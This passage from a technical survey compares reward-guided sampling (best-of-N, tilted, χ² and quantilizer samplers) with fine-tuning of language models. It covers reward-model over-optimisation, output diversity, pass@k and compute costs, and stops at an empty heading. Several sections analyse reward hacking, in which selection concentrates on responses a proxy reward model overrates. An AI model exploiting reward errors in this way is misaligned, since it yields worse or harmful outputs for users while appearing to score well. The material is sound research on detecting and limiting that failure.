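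Exact samples from the tilted distribution at β = 1 have an average true reward of 0.88, however many draws the sampler makes. This may partly explain QAlign's steady gains in school mathematics. Although the fixed target stops extra computation from doing harm, in this example it gives a lower true reward than best-of-N with a well-chosen N, and no other β would raise it above 0.89. Best-of-6 and the tilted distribution return D about equally often (26% and 29% of the time), but best-of-6 almost never returns the rambling response A. The tilted distribution also does badly when β is small. At β = 0.5 it is no better than the reference model, and at β = 0.25 it nearly always returns D.

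### Measuring the decline

Collecting enough human judgements to trace such a curve for a real model would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against a proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

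With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The reference model's gold reward is set to zero, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

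For best-of-N, quadrupling the divergence can require a much larger N. If the gold reward peaked at N = 32, where the divergence is about 2.5, it would return to zero only at a divergence of 10, or about N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data both led to higher gold rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

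Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to raise the gold reward, and far more before over-optimisation lowered it. Equal divergences therefore don't mean equal amounts of optimisation. When the gold reward was plotted against the proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward. A KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

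The experiment is limited because it used a gold model in place of human judges. The gold model also had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so the models may have shared mistakes that people would have noticed.

### Which errors cause a decline

Selecting for an imperfect proxy reward doesn't have to make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose proxy reward is 2 above average then has an expected true reward 1 above average. Selecting for a higher proxy reward raises the expected true reward by half as much, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues use this calculation to argue that something other than this kind of noise must have caused the decline they observed.

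A reward model's error may have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may not protect against such errors. Suppose the reference model produces a score above t with probability 1/t², so one response in 100 million scores above 10,000. A policy that raises this probability to one in 1,000 gains at least 10 units of average reward, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.01. If the probability were exp(−t) instead, raising it to one in 1,000 would require a divergence of about 10.

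Further out in the heavy tail, the same gain requires even less divergence. Producing a score above a million once in 100,000 responses also adds at least 10 units to the average score, at a divergence of about 0.00015. The true reward needn't improve at all, since the extreme scores come from the error. For such a reward, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

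Selecting by a threshold has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds some level, as rewind-and-repeat does. Suppose the proxy's error is independent of the true reward. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward of the kept responses falls back to that of the reference model as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

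Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of the score distributions of actual reward models. They used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Substituting the highest-scoring sequence they found for 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, though a modest sample and one search method could miss rare extreme scores.

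If the tails are light, the errors behind the measured decline probably depend on the response. Certain kinds of bad response, such as D in the example, would then consistently get high scores. Kwa and colleagues also expect real errors to violate their independence assumption.

### How much optimisation the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much more. In their theoretical model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average true reward can exceed the reference model's by at most

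σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

A set of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The highest of n normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. The divergence K sets the limit σ√(2K), because shifting the mean of a normal distribution by that amount gives a divergence of exactly K. A divergence much above ln(pM) therefore gains nothing. Since the divergence of best-of-N is about ln N − 1, N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

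The benefit of extra data is small. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for one based on ln M. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the larger proxies, and exponential tilting gave similar results. The growth is certainly slow, but we can be less sure of its exact form. They added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of more comparisons per prompt.

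The theory implies that if a reward model scores each response by its average true reward given the comparison data, any policy that relies only on those data has equal average proxy and true rewards. Optimising harder can then stop helping, but it can't do harm on average. On this view, true reward declines because reward models score some responses higher than the data justify. A weakness of the theory is that it assumes judging one response reveals nothing about similar ones, whereas actual reward models depend on generalising between them.

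### The best N for a given error

Huang and colleagues ask how well best-of-N can do with a given amount of error in the reward model. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over responses from the reference model π₀. Let π_c be any policy whose quality we want to match. Its coverage number C is the average of π_c(y)/π₀(y) over draws from π_c, which equals one plus the χ² divergence of π_c from π₀. A high C means the reference model rarely produces the responses π_c favours.

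For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that the true reward of best-of-N falls short of π_c's by at most

C/N + √N × ε

The first term shrinks as the pool grows, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a response as good as π_c's. The second term grows because selection can concentrate on the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the scores are accurate except for a fraction 1/N of responses, which the reward model overrates by δ and ranks highest. Then ε is only δ/√N, but best-of-N returns one of these responses about 63% of the time for large N, so the error in its output is on the order of δ, or √N × ε.

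The sum is smallest when N is (2C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 160 draws, and the bound is 0.19. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method based on draws and scores can guarantee a shortfall below about √C × ε, which is 0.03 here. Best-of-N can't reach this limit in general, because for any N there is a problem with good coverage where its shortfall is at least on the order of ε^(2/3), which is much larger than ε when ε is small.

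Best-of-N does reach the limit if no response is more than a modest number of times as likely under π_c as under the reference model. This is a stronger condition than a modest C, because C is only an average of this ratio, which can be far higher for a few responses.

### A χ² penalty

To reach the limit in general, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a χ² penalty. The distribution that maximises average proxy reward minus β/2 times the χ² divergence is

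π_χ(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, r(y) − λ)/β

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor multiplying π₀ grows linearly with the reward, whereas in the tilted distribution it grows exponentially, so a very high score has much less influence.

In the four-response model at β = 0.5, λ is also 0.5, and the factors for A to D are 0, 1, 3 and 5. The target returns B, C and D with probabilities 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Its true reward is 1.20, slightly above that of best-of-6 and well above that of any tilted distribution. It still fails if β is small enough; at β = 0.05, for example, it always returns D.

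The sampler estimates λ from a pool of N draws, then applies rejection sampling with a cap on the factor. It needs on the order of 1/β draws, whereas rejection sampling from the tilted distribution can need exp(1/β). With β = ε/√C, its shortfall is at most on the order of √C × ε, and this guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. In some cases, no β gives the tilted distribution the same guarantee. But a developer normally knows neither ε nor C, so they still have to tune β.

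The experiments used four reward models and 8,192 draws per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Each cell lists the result for best-of-N first, then the result for the χ² sampler.

| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | −5.6, 0.9 | 4.1, 5.6 | 12.1, 12.0 | 13.1, 12.4 |
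| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −5.6, −0.7 | 7.6, 14.3 | 25.4, 24.5 | 16.2, 21.1 |
| MATH | 3.3, 3.4 | 15.4, 18.4 | 41.7, 41.5 | 21.7, 26.7 |

The χ² sampler did better in eight of twelve cases, including two where best-of-N made the model worse than a single draw. Many of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the χ² sampler, because the table uses its best β but keeps N at 8,192 for best-of-N. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly matched or beat the χ² sampler, either in accuracy or in the number of draws needed. Huang and colleagues explain the small differences by noting that answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, which means the stronger coverage condition holds whenever the weaker one does.

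### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-N by judging it on its win rate under the true reward. They also measure the reward model's error differently, as the share e of pairs of reference-model responses that it ranks wrongly.

Ignoring logarithms, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of π_c's by at most about N × e plus an excess term. The excess is the part of π_c's probability that lies above N times the reference model's probability, added up over all responses. The N × e term arises because best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference model, so it can magnify the ranking error e by a factor of at most about N. Provably, no other method based on draws and scores can guarantee a shortfall of a smaller order, so best-of-N with the right N is essentially optimal.

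A large N still makes best-of-N worse, but returning a random response from the top N/M by proxy reward, instead of the single best, prevents this. With N = 100 and M = 4, the program picks at random from the best 25. As N grows, the output approaches a random draw from the top quarter of the reference model's distribution. Rewind-and-repeat has the same target if a quarter of responses reach its threshold. The shortfall is at most on the order of M × e, plus the excess above M, plus 1/N. Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows.

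This rule works well in the four-response model. The top quarter consists of all of D and C and a small part of B, so the rule returns B, C and D with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The true reward is 1.40, and M = 5 raises it to 1.50. But the example suits the rule unusually well, because D, the only overrated response, is rare, and C, ranked just below it, is the best. M = 20 leaves only D, so the choice of M matters as much as the choice of N did. Sriraman and Block report no experiments, and they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when nobody needs to raise N freely.

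### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already proposed this rule for AI agents in general. Her quantilizer ranks possible actions by a utility function and picks at random from the top share q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. Returning a random response from the top 1/M is quantilization with q = 1/M and the reference model as the base distribution.

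The motivation was different, though, because the concern was a utility function that leaves out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Quantilizers limit the damage because no action becomes more than M times as likely as under the base distribution. If every action has a hidden cost of zero or more, the average cost is therefore at most M times the base distribution's. If D had a hidden cost of 100 and the other responses had none, the reference model's average cost would be 5 and the top-quarter rule's would be 20, which is the limit because M is 4.

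Best-of-N has the same guarantee with N in place of M, but the limit loosens with every extra draw. Both guarantees depend on how rarely the reference model produces harmful responses. If one in 1,000 of its responses is harmful and the reward model scores those responses highly, M = 1,000 could make every response harmful.

### Why the two analyses disagree

The theorems of Huang and colleagues and of Sriraman and Block are compatible because they use different measures of success and error. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the hard cases for best-of-N involve rare responses whose true rewards strongly affect the average. These responses hardly affect the win rate, which counts every loss equally, however large the difference in reward.

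If D's true reward were −1,000 instead of 0, best-of-4's win rate against the reference model (counting ties as half) would fall from 69% to 64%, and its average true reward from 1.16 to about −184.

Like Gui and colleagues, Sriraman and Block prefer win rate because people supply only comparisons, and they question whether a numerical true reward exists. Multiplying every score by ten also changes the mean-squared error but not which response best-of-N picks. But they also prove that a small ranking error can't guarantee a good average reward. The choice of measure should depend on the application. Win rate seems fine for comparing the style of chatbot answers, but it is a poor measure where a few responses could do serious harm, which is where over-optimisation matters most.

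The ranking of the proposed remedies also depends on the performance measure. Under win rate, the χ² sampler's shortfall can exceed the top-1/M rule's by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best β.

### Choosing where to stop

Each of these methods has a parameter that the developer must choose. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that chooses it using a calibration set of responses with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a larger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. For best-of-N, HedgeTune finds the N at which the average true reward stops rising. For soft best-of-N, it adjusts β until the proxy score and the true reward are uncorrelated among the returned responses. In the four-response model, the two are uncorrelated under the exact tilted distribution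 near β = 1.04, where the average true reward peaks.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as N increases. The theorem is false as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the half of responses with the lowest proxy scores, 1 for the next 49%, 0 for the next 0.99% and 1 for the top 0.01%. The average is then 0.49 for N = 1, 0.93 for N = 6, 0.06 for N = 500 and almost 1 for N = 100,000. The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as happens when the reward model ranks responses correctly up to some score and wrongly above it. Plotting the average true reward against N before trusting HedgeTune's answer would be a sensible precaution.

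Khalaf and colleagues tested this kind of tuning on 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, using a proxy deliberately made misleading for the highest-scoring responses. When the proxy was misleading for only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N with around 50 or more draws. Tuning also kept the true reward at its peak with small trained reward models. When higher proxy scores went with lower true reward throughout, it was best to ignore the proxy and use the reference model.

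Best-of-Poisson draws a number at random from a Poisson distribution, adds one, samples that many responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its divergence from the reference model is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward. It can over-optimise like best-of-N, so the average number of responses needs to be tuned in the same way.

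Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend the calibration to several models. Their target multiplies the probabilities that different language models assign to a response, each raised to its own power. It can also include reward models through exp(reward). They fit the powers on 200 questions with known answers. A power can be negative, which turns a consistently wrong reward model into a useful signal.

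One test paired a vision-language model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy could be set. The vision-language model alone answered 63% of multiple-choice science questions correctly. As the reward model got worse, the calibrated combination relied on it less, so the combination's accuracy didn't fall with it. Once the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the calibration gave it a negative power and the combination's accuracy rose again.

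A second test, on GSM8K, used scores from four small language models. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the candidate solutions, accuracy was 43.7% for a single draw, 59.4% for the best version of best-of-N and 62.8% for the candidate with the highest calibrated score. When the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, wrote them, a single draw reached 81.5%, best-of-N 84.5% and the calibrated score 84.3%, so calibration did not improve on best-of-N. Both tests had answers that a program could check. For open-ended preferences, the calibration set would need human judgements or a better reward model, and any flaws in those would carry over into the chosen powers.

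## Diversity of outputs under sampling and fine-tuning

Sampling and fine-tuning both move probability towards high-scoring responses, so both can leave users with fewer different responses, even when the scores are right. Researchers use the word "diversity" for at least four things:

- how much the answers to a single prompt differ, such as ten suggested names for a cat
- how much the answers to different prompts differ, which falls if a model opens every reply with the same phrase
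- how many problems a model can solve at least once in k attempts, which pass@k measures
- how well the answers cover the values and opinions of different users

A model that always names a cat Luna and a dog Max varies its output across prompts but not between samples from the same prompt. The range of opinions a model expresses matters to researchers who hope to replace human participants with language models, a use discussed in the Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*.

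### Variety in the target distribution

Suppose response D in the four-response model comes in two wordings, D1 and D2, with reference probabilities 0.04 and 0.01. Both have a reward of 3. Tilting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so D1 stays four times as likely as D2 at every β.

| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | Limit at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of D1 | 0.040 | 0.234 | 0.757 | 0.8 |
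| Probability of D2 | 0.010 | 0.059 | 0.189 | 0.2 |
| Chance that two draws match | 36% | 24% | 61% | 68% |

At β = 1, the output is more varied than the reference model's because the tilt lowers the probability of the rambling response A, which made up half of the reference model's draws. A smaller β concentrates the output on D1 and D2, mostly D1.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity. If all correct answers earn the same reward, no value of β makes the rarer ones more likely relative to the others. If rewards differ, a small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a response with 0.1 more reward becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that is equally likely under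 the reference model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that the optimum of the KL-penalised objective gives every response a nonzero probability, and concludes that the model can't collapse. The mathematics is correct, but a nonzero probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and nobody will ever draw a response that unlikely.

A rarer response can become more likely than a common one if its reward is higher. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the two are equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log-probabilities. For C and the original D, this value of β is 1/ln 3, or about 0.91, and D is more likely than C at any lower β.

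All of this also applies to a sampler that draws exactly from π*. At the same β, sampling can preserve more variety than fine-tuning only if training reduces variety below that of π*.

### An early comparison of RLHF and best-of-N

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-16 on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. RLHF used PPO with β = 0.05, and best-of-16 sampled from the supervised model. As judged by GPT-4, best-of-16 wrote better summaries than RLHF, RLHF was better at following instructions, and both beat supervised fine-tuning alone.

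Kirk and colleagues measured variety for one prompt by drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, with a correction for length, and used a second model to measure how much the summaries differed in meaning. They measured variety across prompts by applying the same measures to one summary of each post. The table gives results for OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, the largest model in a companion experiment, where best-of-N used 64 draws.

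| Measure | Supervised | RLHF | Best-of-64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct word sequences, one prompt | 0.79 | 0.07 | not measured |
| Difference in meaning, one prompt | 0.45 | 0.06 | not measured |
| Distinct word sequences, across prompts | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Difference in meaning, across prompts | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary every time it saw a given post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the supervised model's. RLHF also slightly reduced variety across prompts in the LLaMA models. A third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference between the LLaMA models.

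The missing cells matter most for comparing sampling with fine-tuning. A rough calculation suggests that best-of-N would have kept much more variety than RLHF. If individual responses are improbable and their scores are unrelated to their probabilities, two best-of-N outputs match N²/(2N − 1) times as often as two plain draws, or about eight times as often for N = 16. If one pair of plain summaries in 10,000 matched, so would about one pair of best-of-16 summaries in 1,200. This calculation counts only exact matches, so best-of-N could still favour one style.

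Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity on the instruction task. They suspect this is because their measures suit short texts, whereas answers to instructions were longer and RLHF made them longer still. Their evidence of a large loss of diversity therefore comes from summarisation, where users may need only one good output.

They also varied β from 0.01 to 1. The exact target approaches the supervised model as β grows, so a larger β should have restored variety. Instead, the models trained with a larger β gave summaries for each post that were less varied and generally worse. The target can't explain this result, which points to a problem in training.

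### How training can lose more than the target does

The KL-penalised objective penalises a model only slightly for dropping a rarer answer. A model π that differs from the target distribution π* scores β × KL(π ‖ π*) below the optimum. If the target splits its probability 80:20 between two equally good answers, a model that always gives the likelier one loses β × ln(1/0.8), or 0.22β. At β = 0.001 that is about 0.0002 units of reward, which training noise can easily hide.

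Ordinary gradient updates also favour the likelier answer. For example, a model could have one adjustable number for each of three answers, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. Two answers are correct, with initial probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the third is wrong, with a probability of 0.5. Gradient ascent on average reward raises each correct answer's number in proportion to the answer's current probability, so the likelier one gains faster. When 99% of the output is correct, the odds between the two correct answers have risen from 4:1 to about 30:1, whereas the tilted distribution would have kept them at 4:1.

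An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues seems to show this happening. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either answer equally if the format was correct. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The exact target would have kept the original odds, so it doesn't explain why any run settled on 2. The paper's title attributes the collapse to the objective, but here training seems to have reduced diversity much more than the exact target would.

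Limits on what the network can represent can reduce diversity further, as in Dymetman's experiment with 27 strings. When β is small, even a slight advantage in correctness outweighs a large loss of diversity. Suppose the best varied policy that the network can represent is right 98% of the time at a divergence of 1 from the reference model, and a repetitive policy is always right at a divergence of 6. The repetitive policy then scores higher on the objective whenever β is below 0.02/5, or 0.004.

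Changes to the training algorithm can help preserve diversity. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) adjust how much credit each sampled response gets and how far an update can move its probability. They report that models trained this way stay diverse throughout training and perform better at the end. Since only the algorithm changed, this suggests that the target is not the only cause of the loss of diversity.

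### A test on open-ended prompts

GX-Chen and colleagues also propose changing the target. They choose a common response above some reward threshold as an anchor, and give every other response above the threshold a bonus of β times the log of how many times rarer it is than the anchor. At β = 1, D2 would get an extra ln 4, or 1.39, and become as likely as D1. A sampler could use the same bonus if it had access to the reference model's probabilities. But taken literally, the new target makes every response above the threshold equally likely, including the huge number of odd strings that a reward model scores too highly.

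They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, with a reward model trained on preferences. They then drew ten answers to each prompt in a set that calls for varied replies, and measured quality with a second reward model that was not used in training. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. The last two rows both use the bonus, the first with the KL penalty in its usual order and the second with it reversed.

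| Model | Quality score | Distinct word sequences | Difference in meaning | Distinct ideas per ten answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Bonus, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Bonus, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning slightly reduced the number of distinct ideas, but the drop is well within the margin of error. The outputs became more varied in wording and somewhat less varied in meaning. These changes are much smaller than the collapse in diversity that Kirk and colleagues saw in summaries, although the model had already been through a chat model's usual training and may have lost some variety before the test. The comparison doesn't include a sampler, so it doesn't show whether best-of-N with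 the same reward model would have kept more variety at equal quality.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a reference model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, while a tuned model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, the tuned model's pass@1 is 45% and the reference model's is 16%. With 128 attempts, the tuned model reaches 50% and the reference model reaches 96%.

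*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards made models more accurate on their first attempt at mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems, but that their reference models solved more of the problems when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts at each. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter reference model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts at each. Results were similar across the six training algorithms compared.

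Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The reference model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the reference model's advantage.

The target distribution doesn't explain the tuned model's loss in pass@k either. With right-or-wrong rewards, tilting raises the odds of a correct answer on every problem, so exact samples from the target would have a higher pass@k than the reference model at every k. The loss must come from training, or from how training on some problems affects others. But sampling from the target requires a checker for each new problem, which the tuned model doesn't need. The reference model's pass@k is the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect checker, so a user without a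 checker can't obtain that accuracy just by drawing more responses.

Other experiments found smaller losses or none:

- *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their reference models up to k = 16. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gap narrowed. The test stopped before the range where Yue and colleagues usually saw the curves cross.
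- Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, rewarding the share of tests passed. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%.

Bagirov and colleagues train the model to maximize the highest reward in a group of k attempts instead of the average reward. Each response gets credit for the highest reward in every group that contains it. With k = 2 and three responses that earn 0, 0.5 and 1, the first two get equal credit, because each belongs to one pair whose best reward is 0.5 and one whose best reward is 1. A mediocre answer then has no advantage over a failed attempt at something different. This method raised the best-of-k score by up to 3.7 points over the methods they compared it with.

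*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the usual KL penalty with divergences that penalize a model for dropping responses the reference model gives, and reports improvements in both pass@1 and pass@k. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the reversed KL penalty suggests why this could help. At β = 0.001, two responses that are equally probable under the reference model but differ in reward by 0.1 end up at odds of about 200:1, compared with 10⁴³:1 under the usual penalty.

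These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues expect that longer training and better exploration could change the result. The experiments therefore don't establish a permanent limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

### More correct answers and worse votes

A high pass@k doesn't guarantee that voting works. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer by three different solutions, each with probability 0.12, and one wrong answer by a single solution with probability 0.17. The remaining 0.47 is spread over 47 other wrong answers. A vote over many draws picks the correct answer, by 36% to 17%. Sharpening the distribution by raising each solution's probability to the power 4 increases the correct answer's share to 43%, so a single draw is right more often. But it also increases the wrong answer's share to 57%, so the vote now picks the wrong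 answer.

This helps explain why sharpening usually made majority votes less accurate in the tests by Yang, Sun and Ma. In one setting, sharpening raised the average share of correct solutions from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer went from leading its strongest rival by an average of 13.2 points to trailing it by 7.2. Voting accuracy fell most on competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model, where a plain vote over eight draws scored 34.1%, a sharpened vote 15.7%, and a single draw 21.5%.

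For these votes, Yang, Sun and Ma drew eight ordinary responses rather than fresh samples from the power distribution, and weighted each vote by the response's probability cubed, which is the correct weight for α = 4. With so few draws, the most probable response can easily outweigh the other seven combined and decide the vote alone. They found that a weighted vote gave the same answer as repeated power sampling on 99.55% of questions, but in that check they weighted the particles from a Power-SMC run, not ordinary draws. Part of the drop may therefore be due to the small pool.

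Their rank-based weights beat the plain vote in five of nine settings, tied in one and never lost by more than about a point.

Tilting by a preference reward doesn't have the same bias against answers that can be reached by several routes. If the three correct solutions have equal rewards, they keep their combined advantage over any wrong answer that scores no higher. A vote can still pick a wrong answer if the reward model scores a wrong solution too highly, and a small β makes that more likely.

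### Different rewards for different users

Varying outputs at random satisfies users less often than tailoring outputs to each user. In the earlier example, 60% of people firmly prefer short answers and 40% firmly prefer long ones, and a single reward model fitted to their preferences scores short answers 0.41 higher. If the reference model produces both lengths equally often, the tilted distribution at β = 1 gives short answers 60% of the time, which matches the population, but a random user gets their preferred length only 52% of the time. As β approaches zero, everyone gets short answers, which suits 60% of users and never suits the rest. If each user had a separate reward that scored their preferred length 3 higher, the same sampler at β = 1 would give each user that length 95% of the time.

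A sampler can make this change without training the language model. It can score the same sixteen drafts with a different reward for each user and change β between requests, using a small value for a factual question and a larger one for brainstorming. However, if only 1% of draws have the style a user wants, a pool of sixteen contains one just 15% of the time. The problem is worse if the reference model has already lost variety in fine-tuning, which is why Kirk and colleagues suggest that a supervised model may be a better starting point for sampling than one trained with RLHF. A reward fitted to a few comparisons from one person will also contain more errors for the sampler to exploit.

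Another solution is multi-objective fine-tuning, in which developers train one model on many weightings of several rewards. The model takes the weighting as part of its input, so a user can later ask for more brevity or more caution and get a suitable answer from a single generation. UniARM applies the same idea to the reward model that guides a frozen language model. Developers can also combine separately tuned models when sampling. Both approaches work best when developers know the relevant preferences in advance. If a user wants something that none of the training objectives cover, a tuned model needs more training, while a sampler needs only a new way to score outputs.

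## Compute cost, and training a model on sampled outputs

Whether sampling or tuning takes less total compute depends mostly on how many prompts the model will answer, because sampling uses extra compute on every prompt, while tuning is done once.

### A break-even estimate

Faria and Smith estimate that the DPO run they compared with QAlign, on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For the sampler, a common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each token that a model generates or reads. Generating a token then takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, and a reward model of the same size needs as many again to score it. If responses are 500 tokens long, the cost per prompt is about

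- 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations for 1,024 scored responses
- 2.6 × 10¹⁴ for 16 scored responses
- 8 × 10¹² for one unscored response from the tuned model.

Dividing the compute used for tuning by the extra compute that sampling uses per prompt gives a break-even point of about 1,100 prompts at 1,024 draws per prompt, and 71,000 prompts at 16 draws. A service that handles a million prompts a day would reach 71,000 in under two hours.

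This assumes that a reward model already exists, which the sampler needs and DPO doesn't. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and DPO takes about eight because it also runs the reference model. Training a reward model once on the same pairs would therefore take about three quarters as much compute as the DPO run, so the sampler could save much less.

| Prompts after which tuning is cheaper | 16 draws | 1,024 draws |
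| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model already exists | 71,000 | 1,100 |
| Reward model has to be trained | 18,000 | 270 |

These figures are rough because they leave out the compute used to read the prompt and any failed training runs. They also count all operations equally, but generating in small batches leaves part of a chip's capacity idle while it waits for memory, so the operation count understates the chip time sampling needs. PPO would take more compute than DPO, and it usually keeps four models in memory.

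The estimate also doesn't account for quality. In Faria and Smith's tests, the DPO model roughly matched QAlign only when it took a majority vote over 1,024 of its own responses. That vote needs no scoring, so it takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per question. QAlign scores its responses but generates half as many tokens, so it uses about the same amount of compute. If a developer wants that level of accuracy and would use the vote anyway, tuning never saves enough compute to make up for the compute it requires.

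### Waiting time

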